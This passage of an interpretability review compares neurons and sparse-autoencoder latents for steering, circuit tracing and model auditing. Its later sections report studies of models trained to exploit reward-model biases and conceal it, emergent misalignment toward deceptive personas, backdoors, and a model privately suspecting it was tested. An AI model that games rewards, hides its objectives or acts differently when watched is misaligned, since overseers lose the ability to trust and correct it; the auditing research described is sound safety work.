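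h′ = h + D(z′ − z) = (3, 1) + (0 − 2) × (1, 0) = (1, 1)

The alternative is to give the network the edited reconstruction, which drops the error.

| Edit | Result with error kept | Result with error dropped |
|---|---|---|
| No change | (3, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Latent switched off | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Latent doubled | (5, 1) | (4, 0) |

With the error dropped, the activation changes even when nobody has edited anything.

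Keeping the error doesn't guarantee a realistic edit, because the network might never produce (1, 1) on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore suggest further controls, such as edits of the same size along other directions and replacement values that the latent takes in ordinary text. They also suggest measuring effects on things the edit wasn't meant to change.

The error can also contain information useful for a task. Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. On average, GPT-2 gives the correct name a logit about 3.3 higher than the other name, which makes it about 27 times as likely. They removed what the SAE could reconstruct, leaving the average activation plus the error. If the model then does no better than with the average alone, the error contains little that matters for the task.

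Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with a dictionary built from labels. Its vector for "Mary" is the average activation on sentences where Mary is the correct answer, minus the overall average. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, they subtracted the Mary vector and added the Mike vector. Some SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, including recent designs such as gated and TopK SAEs, allowed edits about as effective as these. But templates generate those sentences, so labeling them takes almost no effort, and there is little reason to train an SAE just to make these edits.

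### Choosing which latent to push

Early results made SAEs look promising for steering. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda started from a known method for making GPT-2 XL's completions angry, which adds the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and "Calm". They ran the "Anger" activation through an SAE and found that the most active latent, which accounted for 16 per cent of the total latent activity, clearly represented anger. For the same share of angry completions, adding only this latent's direction did less damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text than adding the whole difference.

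The same approach was less successful with weddings. The original vector was the model's activations on a sentence about constantly talking about weddings, minus its activations on the negated sentence. When Conmy and Nanda kept only the latents with obvious meanings, steering became much worse. Some latents that were active on the negated sentence were very important, and the researchers didn't know why. But the SAE did help them improve the original vector by removing two directions that represented blank spaces, which also stopped the model from writing double spaces.

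Later comparisons were less favourable to SAEs. AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark from Wu and colleagues, is subtitled "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, based on AxBench and similar benchmarks, that SAEs are generally worse than simple methods that use labels, such as probes and differences of means. Labels give these methods an advantage, but it is a fair one in most practical cases because anyone who wants to steer towards a named concept can usually write a few examples of it.

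Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied in 2025 with *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*. According to Mueller and colleagues, the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. For example, a latent that is active whenever a text mentions capital cities might only detect the topic, while another makes the model name a capital. A researcher who picks the latent whose activity best matches the concept will usually get one that only detects it, and may wrongly blame the sparse autoencoder when steering fails.

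This is a good reason to choose latents by their effects, and it may explain part of the gap. But choosing them this way makes SAEs harder to use, because someone has to estimate each candidate's effect on the output. A single latent also probably leaves out part of the concept that a difference of means would include, since probes in Mueller and colleagues' experiments generally needed about ten latents before their accuracy stopped improving.

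### A large gap in language control

CLaS-Bench (Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a difference of means in the residual stream scored 84.5 on a measure that combines the two, while the equivalent method with SAE latents scored 42.3.

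A score twice as high is a strong reason to try the simpler method first. But as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, the experiment doesn't isolate the SAE as the cause. The best residual-stream result came from layer 20 and the best SAE result from layer 25, and the layers available to the two methods differed. Both used a strength of 5, but the size of the change to the activations also depends on the length of the steering vector. A strength of 5 moves the activations by 10 if the vector has length 2, and by 2.5 if it has length 0.5.

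Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate these factors. Researchers would combine each dictionary with the same rules for selecting units and deciding when to intervene. They would also test directions from the raw activations, and give every method the same labels and amount of tuning. Until someone runs this experiment, the benchmark can be used to choose between two complete procedures but not to judge SAE latents in general.

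### Neurons as steering vectors

Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a context-gated steering vector because it adds its output vector to the residual stream whenever it is active. They steered open-weight models with the output vectors of selected neurons and found that this worked about as well as steering methods that require training.

They chose the neurons as they had for detection, partly by their J-lens readings. This avoids the problem that Arad and colleagues found with SAE latents, because the J-lens describes what a neuron writes, regardless of what makes it fire. It also means that the results depend heavily on the selection, since some of the hundreds of thousands of output vectors will probably point in a useful direction for almost any purpose. Researchers also learn little about what a neuron normally does from steering with its output vector, because they decide when and how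 strongly to add it.

When to push can matter as much as where. In a widely read experiment, GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that changed its MLP weights without any training. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit amounts to steering of the form

h′ = h + (s · h) d

The edit's direction d is fixed, but its strength, s · h, depends on the current activations. A neuron works in much the same way, except that its strength is a nonlinear function of its input. The small model often got stuck repeating itself, so Astra built d from short made-up texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than using the model's real answers. Wang and colleagues then improved the edit by training s without changing d, so part of the benefit came from applying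 d at the right moments.

### Changing one concept without changing others

Most steering tests check whether the intended concept changes, and perhaps whether the text is still fluent. Mueller and colleagues also checked whether other concepts changed. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or fantasy), and trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, they found the latent that correlated best with it. They set this latent to five times its maximum activation, kept the reconstruction error, and used a probe on the model's last layer to measure which concepts changed.

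By the usual measures, the latents looked well separated, since most responded to only one concept. The researchers therefore expected clean steering. They measured it with two ratios:

selectivity = effect on the intended concept / total effect of the same latent on unrelated concepts

independence = effect on the intended concept / total effect of unrelated latents on that concept

If a latent raises the score for positive sentiment by 2 and changes the scores for unrelated concepts by a total of 4, its selectivity is 0.5. The table gives the averages for SAEs trained on sentences in which the concepts were weakly correlated. A shift SAE is trained on the differences between pairs of activations.

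| SAE design | Pythia-70M selectivity | Pythia-70M independence | Gemma 2 2B selectivity | Gemma 2 2B independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Shift SAE | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

On average, then, the unrelated effects added up to more than the intended effect for every design. Each one can still be small, because the denominator of selectivity is their sum. For a sentiment latent, that sum would cover two voices, two tenses and four domains, so at a selectivity of 0.5 the average side effect would be a quarter as large as the intended effect. Five times the maximum activation is also an extreme setting, and side effects might be smaller at ordinary strengths. Even so, the standard measures did not reveal them.

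When the researchers steered two latents at once, the change in a concept was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each one separately, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every reported case. For example, if a sentiment latent raises the sentiment score by 2 and a tense latent raises it by 0.5, steering both raises it by 2.5. The latents do not interact, but steering the tense latent still changes the sentiment. Researchers therefore can't infer from additive effects that two mechanisms are independent.

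Adding steering vectors doesn't always add their effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one.

A small example shows how the strength of a push could change its meaning. Let s be the strength, and suppose later layers compute

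score for task A = ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(s − 2)

score for task B = ReLU(s − 2)

At s = 2, task A scores 2 and task B scores 0, and at s = 4 the scores are reversed. The direction has no single meaning because its effect on the network differs on each side of the threshold.

The two results are compatible, since Hewitt trained vectors to behave this way, while Mueller and colleagues used latents from an SAE. Hewitt's experiment means that a test at one strength is weak evidence of what happens at another, and that researchers can't assume a combination of safe edits will be safe. It doesn't show that ordinary features change meaning with strength.

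There may be a usable range of steering strengths. When Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE latents related to social biases and political ideologies, the same range worked for all of them. Researchers also need a suitable test for damage; Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the harm steering does to a model's written answers.

### Circuits made of latents

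Steering shows what a unit can do when researchers change its value. To explain an answer, they also need to know which units the model used and how those units affected one another. They describe this with a circuit, a graph whose nodes are units, such as neurons or latents, and whose edges are the effects of earlier units on later ones.

Marks and colleagues (2025) built "sparse feature circuits" from SAE latents and included the SAEs' reconstruction errors as separate nodes. Without these nodes, a circuit would describe a model degraded by its SAEs. But error nodes have no description, so the explanation is incomplete if an important effect passes through one.

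Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers described in 2025, use cross-layer transcoders in place of MLP layers. For each prompt, the researchers hold the remaining nonlinear steps fixed, so that each unit's effect on the next can be calculated by multiplication. They can then trace an answer back through intermediate steps. When a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas", for example, the graph should show whether "Texas" is an intermediate step toward "Austin".

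Such graphs have produced some of the most detailed explanations of language models. But a transcoder can match a layer's output using a different calculation from the layer's own, and it was unclear how much the dictionary contributed to these explanations. Arora and colleagues point out that the Anthropic researchers compared their transcoders with neurons selected by how active they were, not by how much they affected the answer. A very active neuron might have nothing to do with the answer, so this comparison could easily make neurons look worse than they are.

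### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues made the missing comparison in January 2026, using a grammar test that Marks and colleagues had also used. The model has to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a verb that agrees with the subject. For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. The two sentences in each pair differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

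They scored the model by how strongly it preferred the correct verb, measured as the difference between the two verbs' logits. To remove a unit, they set it to its average value across the dataset. They then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything removed) / (whole model − everything removed)

completeness = (circuit removed − everything removed) / (whole model − everything removed)

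Suppose the whole model scores the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, and the gap falls to 0.5 with every unit removed. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.65, its faithfulness is (3.65 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.9. If removing only the circuit leaves a gap of 0.85, its completeness is (0.85 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.1. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Measuring completeness helps detect backup units outside the circuit that can produce the same behavior.

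Removing every possible combination of units would take too long, so the researchers had to estimate which ones matter. The usual method, integrated gradients, gradually moves a unit from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other. It averages the slope of the score along the way and multiplies that average by the total change in the unit's value. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each of which needed a backward pass through the network.

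They also used a method called RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats each nonlinear part of the model as a fixed multiplier, with the value it has on the current prompt, and calculates

importance = change in the unit × slope of the score in the simplified model

Gated neurons need a correction because they multiply two inputs. In the earlier example, a gate input of 4 and an up-projection of 2 gave an activation of about 7.9. Multiplying each input by its slope credits the gate with 7.9 and the up-projection with another 7.9, which is twice the activation in total. RelP halves the slopes so that the credits add up to the activation. Otherwise, an effect would double at each gated MLP layer it passed through.

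When Arora and colleagues used the activations of the MLP's hidden units as neurons, instead of the entries of its output vector, their circuits were about 100 times smaller. SAE latents still had a slight advantage with integrated gradients, but RelP closed the gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with about 459,000 neurons for each token.

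The same general pattern held for two Gemma 2 models and for circuits found without paired sentences. Quadrupling the width of the smaller Gemma model's SAEs didn't change the size of the SAE circuits much. The comparison may even favour the SAEs slightly, because the whole reconstruction error at a given point can count as a single node in a circuit.

On this evidence, sparsity is no longer a good reason to prefer SAE latents for tracing circuits. But the result is narrower than the paper's title, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, suggests, because subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour and the sentences came from templates. The result also concerns the number of units, not how easy they are to interpret, so two hundred well-described latents could still explain the behaviour better than two hundred neurons with confusing descriptions.

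The connections between neurons are much less sparse. Starting with the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges, too many for anyone to read one by one, to reach faithfulness above 80 per cent. They got the best results by counting only direct effects between neurons, excluding effects that passed through other MLP layers.

### What the causal benchmarks compare

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, provides standard tasks for testing such methods. Arora and colleagues used its circuit track to test RelP on Llama 3.1. The score is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. RelP scored 0.08, tying with an older method that also uses a single gradient estimate. The better of two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10, and choosing parts at random scored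 0.74.

The parts in these circuits are whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the scores compare ways of finding important parts and can't show whether neurons or SAE latents are the better unit. Mueller and colleagues cite MIB, along with AxBench, as evidence that SAEs are worse than supervised methods at isolating known concepts. That also differs from comparing SAEs with neurons, because supervised directions have the benefit of labels.

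### From Dallas to Austin in neurons

To see whether neuron circuits are readable, Arora and colleagues repeated a well-known Anthropic example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and kept the 257 neurons whose importance was at least 0.5 per cent of the total score of the top five next tokens. They used automated descriptions to pick out 23 neurons with especially meaningful roles and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

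Anthropic had found the same categories in a different model using cross-layer transcoders. This is good evidence that the steps are part of how language models solve the problem, not a product of one method. It is weaker evidence that the neuron circuit as a whole is readable, since the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and had excluded 12 others from all their circuits by hand.

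They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, generally in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. Some of these multipliers push neurons well outside their usual range, so the results are better evidence of what the groups can do than of what they normally do.

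Another experiment made milder changes to a single neuron in the "say a capital" group. The neuron's automated description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Across 50 similar questions, the researchers scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value. In most cases, this was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The model had evidently worked out the state, and this neuron helped determine whether it went on to the capital.

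Such decisive neurons may be unusual. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want automatic ways to group neurons and describe the groups, which would make the group, rather than the neuron, the unit people interpret.

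## Which unit finds concepts nobody has labelled

A probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought to label. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) points out that most safety tests have a similar weakness, because people write them and can only test for risks they have already imagined.

Defenders of SAEs often say the method is most useful for discovering unknown concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between tasks where the concept is an input and tasks where it is an output. The concept is an input when someone asks whether a text mentions dogs, and an output when someone asks what makes people click on a headline, where the answer might be "surprise". Surprise is a familiar idea, but it counts as unknown here because the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand.

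### Does the distinction explain the failures?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have done badly at detecting, steering and removing concepts that researchers had already chosen. They say this is because probes on the raw activations avoid the SAE's reconstruction error, and SAE steering has to compete with prompting, which works well because companies train language models to follow instructions. But neither probing nor prompting is much help to someone who doesn't know what to detect or ask for.

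Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 headlines are about protests, and 3 per cent of readers click on these, compared with 2 per cent for the others. A latent for protests is active on only 60 of the 100, and on nothing else, so it misses 40 per cent of the protest headlines. But the headlines that activate it have a click rate of 3 per cent and the rest average 2.04 per cent, so a researcher can still form the right hypothesis, that headlines about protests get more clicks. The researcher can then label all the headlines for protests and test the hypothesis directly, without the SAE.

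Checking the latents an SAE suggests protects against faulty latents but not missing ones. If the SAE has no latent for protests, checking its other latents won't reveal that. SAEs trained with different seeds also learn partly different latents, so a concept's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

The distinction follows from how the methods work, so it isn't just an excuse for the failures. But it doesn't establish that SAEs are better than other methods at discovery, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues, whom Peng and colleagues cite for negative results on detection, also tried SAEs on two tasks closer to discovery: finding misleading patterns in datasets and recognising poor-quality datasets. The SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without them gave similar results.

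### Hypotheses about text

The best evidence for SAEs as discovery tools comes from a 2025 study by the same five researchers as *Position*. They had collections of texts in which each text had a value, such as a headline's engagement, and they wanted to find which concepts predicted that value without choosing candidates beforehand.

They first trained an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text. Then they selected the latents that best predicted the value and had a language model describe each one, which turned it into a hypothesis of the form "headlines about X receive more engagement". The concepts in their SAE for headlines included protests, economic inequality and cats.

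The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than selecting entries of the embeddings directly, asking a language model for hypotheses, or using topic models or short sequences of words. Human raters also found the SAE's hypotheses more helpful. However, newer language models may be better at proposing hypotheses than those available in 2025.

This result is weaker evidence about which unit to use for interpreting a network. The researchers wanted to learn about headlines, so it didn't matter whether the embedding model itself used the SAE's concepts. The entries of an embedding are also a poor substitute for neurons, because their axes, like those of the residual stream, may have no particular meaning.

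Peng and colleagues also describe how SAEs were applied to the human judgements that companies use to train chatbots. The SAEs revealed that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. Researchers could have used labels to test for either pattern, but only if they had already thought of it.

Their other main example does concern a network's own computation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used sparse dictionaries to study how a model wrote a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", latents were already active for words rhyming with "it" and for "rabbit", which would end the second line. Further experiments confirmed that the model was planning the rhyme. A probe could have found this only if someone had guessed "rabbit". The J-lens might have found it without a dictionary, since "rabbit" was a word the model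 later wrote. It would probably have been less useful for the study's 36 + 59 example, where one latent responded to adding a number near 40 to a number near 50, because no single word names that concept.

### The hunt for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested discovery by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku a flaw and challenging four teams to work out what it was.

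The flaw involved reward models, networks that imitate human ratings and help to train chatbots. The researchers trained Haiku on invented documents claiming that reward models had 52 strange preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five too, along with new ones described in a prompt, so it had apparently learned to produce whatever its training or prompt indicated reward models would rate highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal this.

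The teams knew only a brief outline of the model's training and that they were looking for potentially concerning behaviour. Three of them received the model's weights and training data, including 4.5 million passages, of which about 450 were the invented documents. Finding those documents was essentially enough to identify the behaviour.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Time elapsed | Total researcher time |
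|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data and SAEs | An SAE latent | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 2 | Weights, data and SAEs | SAEs and prefilled answers, then a latent | 11 hours | 31 hours |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no SAEs | Prefilled answers, then a keyword search | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Not found | Over 14 hours | Over 70 hours |

Team 1, a single researcher, gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and inspected the latents most active on the final full stop. After checking almost 200, the researcher found one that activated on text about reward models' preferences. The training passages that activated it most included the invented documents.

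Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue. One opening was a private note about what the model should remember not to mention. Over hundreds of attempts, the continuations kept referring to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. But the team had found the invented documents slightly earlier by searching for Carlos Mendoza, a fictional name that appeared in both the documents and the model's answers.

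The times don't compare the tools fairly. Teams 1 and 2 started as one team, which the organisers split after one member solved the puzzle in 90 minutes. Team 1's time is the fastest individual result from that larger group, and the remaining members took longer than the team without SAEs. Access to the data probably mattered more than the tools. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only sampled the model's answers, as Team 4 did. Team 3 then searched the training data, which Team 4 didn't have.

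### What simpler searches would have found

After the exercise, Marks and colleagues tested a semantic search. A small separate model turned the query and each document into vectors, and the search ranked the documents by closeness to the query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th. The search never used the model under investigation, so it couldn't have uncovered anything hidden inside that model. Team 1's latent may likewise have responded only to the topic of AI systems behaving strangely.

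Team 4 could also have learned more from reading the model's outputs. The model had learned not to reveal its secret in conversations, but it did so more often when continuing other kinds of text. When the researchers asked it to complete passages about "the assistant", 57 of 500 completions revealed crucial information. With an empty prompt, 12 of 500 did. Team 3 had tried empty prompts but missed the relevant passages. These methods may have worked unusually well because the training documents stated the secret outright, whereas they may not state a flaw that arises by accident.

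SAEs did better than semantic search when the text gave no hint of the answer. Semantic search usually failed to find a conversation in which the model added chocolate to a recipe, because the conversation never mentioned AI or reward models. The relevant SAE latents could still be active there. The researchers also gave the model 100 ordinary questions and checked which latents were active on the marker that opens its answer. Of the SAE's million latents, 83 were active there more than 90 per cent of the time, and two of these concerned reward models' preferences. An auditor with no particular suspicion could easily read all 83 descriptions.

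This is the study's best evidence that SAEs can reveal what a model conceals. But the researchers already knew the answer, and they thought to examine this marker only after noticing that one of the relevant latents was often active on it. They concluded that interpretability could in principle help auditors, and that more blind exercises were needed to establish whether it does in practice.

One puzzle isn't enough to show which tool is best, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) notes that the automated auditors companies use largely failed on the models trained to resist them.

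Rosu and Wang then used reinforcement learning to improve an auditor that only converses with its target. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on models with hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, and its skills carried over to *AuditBench* models. Questioning a model is therefore becoming a stronger baseline for interpretability methods.

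### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Discovery can also start from a known problem whose cause is unknown. Researchers found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations, a problem called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the models. They knew which models misbehaved and had the versions from before fine-tuning.

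OpenAI describes a two-step search for such cases. The first step shortlists the latents whose activations differ most between the two models. The second steers the model with each shortlisted latent and has a language model grade the answers for misbehaviour. Steering with every latent would take too much compute, but the shortlist can leave out a latent that causes the behaviour. For example, a latent that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 without affecting the behaviour may displace one that causes it but rises only from 0.05 to 0.15.

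The researchers found several latents that seemed to represent misaligned personas. The most effective was a "toxic persona" latent, which could make the model more or less misaligned. It could also distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes detected misalignment before the researchers' tests of the models' answers did. A larger or better-chosen set of prompts might have caught the problem just as early, but the latent was at least a useful addition to the tests they had.

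*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened latents for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened ones related to safety and the model's identity as an assistant. Steering previously aligned models with a single latent produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to the latents that caused the behaviour, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

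An SAE may not have been necessary to find the persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which separately fine-tuned models converged on nearly the same direction in activation space. The paper also extracts a persona subspace before any misaligned fine-tuning and compares it with random subspaces of the same size. Because these different methods lead to the same kind of object, the persona is also less likely to be an artefact of SAEs.

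The SAE's advantage was that its latents were easier to interpret, because each comes with texts that activate it. A difference between two models' activations is a list of numbers that someone still has to interpret. Researchers could also look for texts whose activations lie far along that difference, but they would need to check several kinds of text to avoid being misled by the top examples.

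### Comparing models without a dictionary

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tests whether an auditor can skip the dictionary altogether. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of unrelated web text and subtracts one activation vector from the other:

d = h_fine-tuned − h_original

It then translates d into words and steers the model with it. If fine-tuning a model on cookery shifted its activations towards food even at the start of a news article, d would reveal the topic without anyone having to name it first.

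The researchers gave this information to an agent built on GPT-5, including a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. A second agent received only the unsteered answers. Neither agent had a description of the fine-tuning. The agent with the activation differences was better at working out the purpose of the training. Narrow training may be unusually easy to detect this way, because varied training does not necessarily push activations in one consistent direction.

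*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares weights instead. For each matrix, it splits the change made by fine-tuning into pieces in order of size:

W_fine-tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is a piece's size, and the u and v vectors have length 1. The method keeps only the first piece. If the sizes were 10, 1 and 1, that piece would account for 100/102, or 98 per cent, of the squared size of the change. The method can isolate implanted behaviours because narrow fine-tuning concentrates its changes in the first piece.

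Verbal descriptions of activations are another alternative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that such descriptions helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic already knew from Claude Sonnet 4.5 that this could happen, so the descriptions only showed where it did. On an auditing benchmark, agents with these descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the training data, which had been crucial in the 2025 exercise.

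### Auditing with neurons

Neurons offer a direct way to compare two versions of a model. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights but leaves it in the same place in the network, so a researcher can compare the same neuron before and after. The latents of two separately trained SAEs have no such correspondence. Using one SAE for both models avoids this problem, but it may lack a latent for whatever changed.

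Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. They identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and built auditing methods that could find those behaviours from the weights. Neurons also helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours.

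Research has found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This makes auditing easier because a description of a neuron in the original model can remain useful after fine-tuning. The finding also fits the research on personas, which traced misalignment to latents and a subspace that existed before the harmful training. Agreement between results from neurons, latents and subspaces is better evidence about the networks than a result from any one of them.

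The same approach helped explain what happens when researchers train a model to forget hazardous information about cybersecurity. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Researchers could easily miss this if they tested only the model's answers, since accuracy falls whether the knowledge is hidden or removed.

These results weaken the claim that discovery requires a learned dictionary. Peng and colleagues reject neurons because many seem to encode several concepts, and they say SAE latents are much easier to explain accurately. But an auditor mainly needs a list of candidates and some way to tell what each one does, and neurons can provide both without dictionary training. The distinction between known and unknown concepts remains useful, but it is a reason to use unsupervised methods in general, not SAEs in particular.

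Neurons aren't necessarily better, because comparing them across versions requires an earlier model, which an outside auditor may not have, and can't isolate a flaw that was already present in that model. Team 1 needed only one version to find its latent. Someone could also have listed the neurons most active on Team 1's sentence, but no team solved the puzzle this way.

Deciding between neurons and SAE latents requires a blind audit of the same models, with some auditors using neurons and others using latents. Both groups would need equal access to the original model, its training data and its answers. A third group should have the same access but no interpretability tool. The *AuditBench* models would allow many more trials than the 2025 exercise. The same language model should describe the neurons and the latents, because otherwise one group might win only because its descriptions were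 better.
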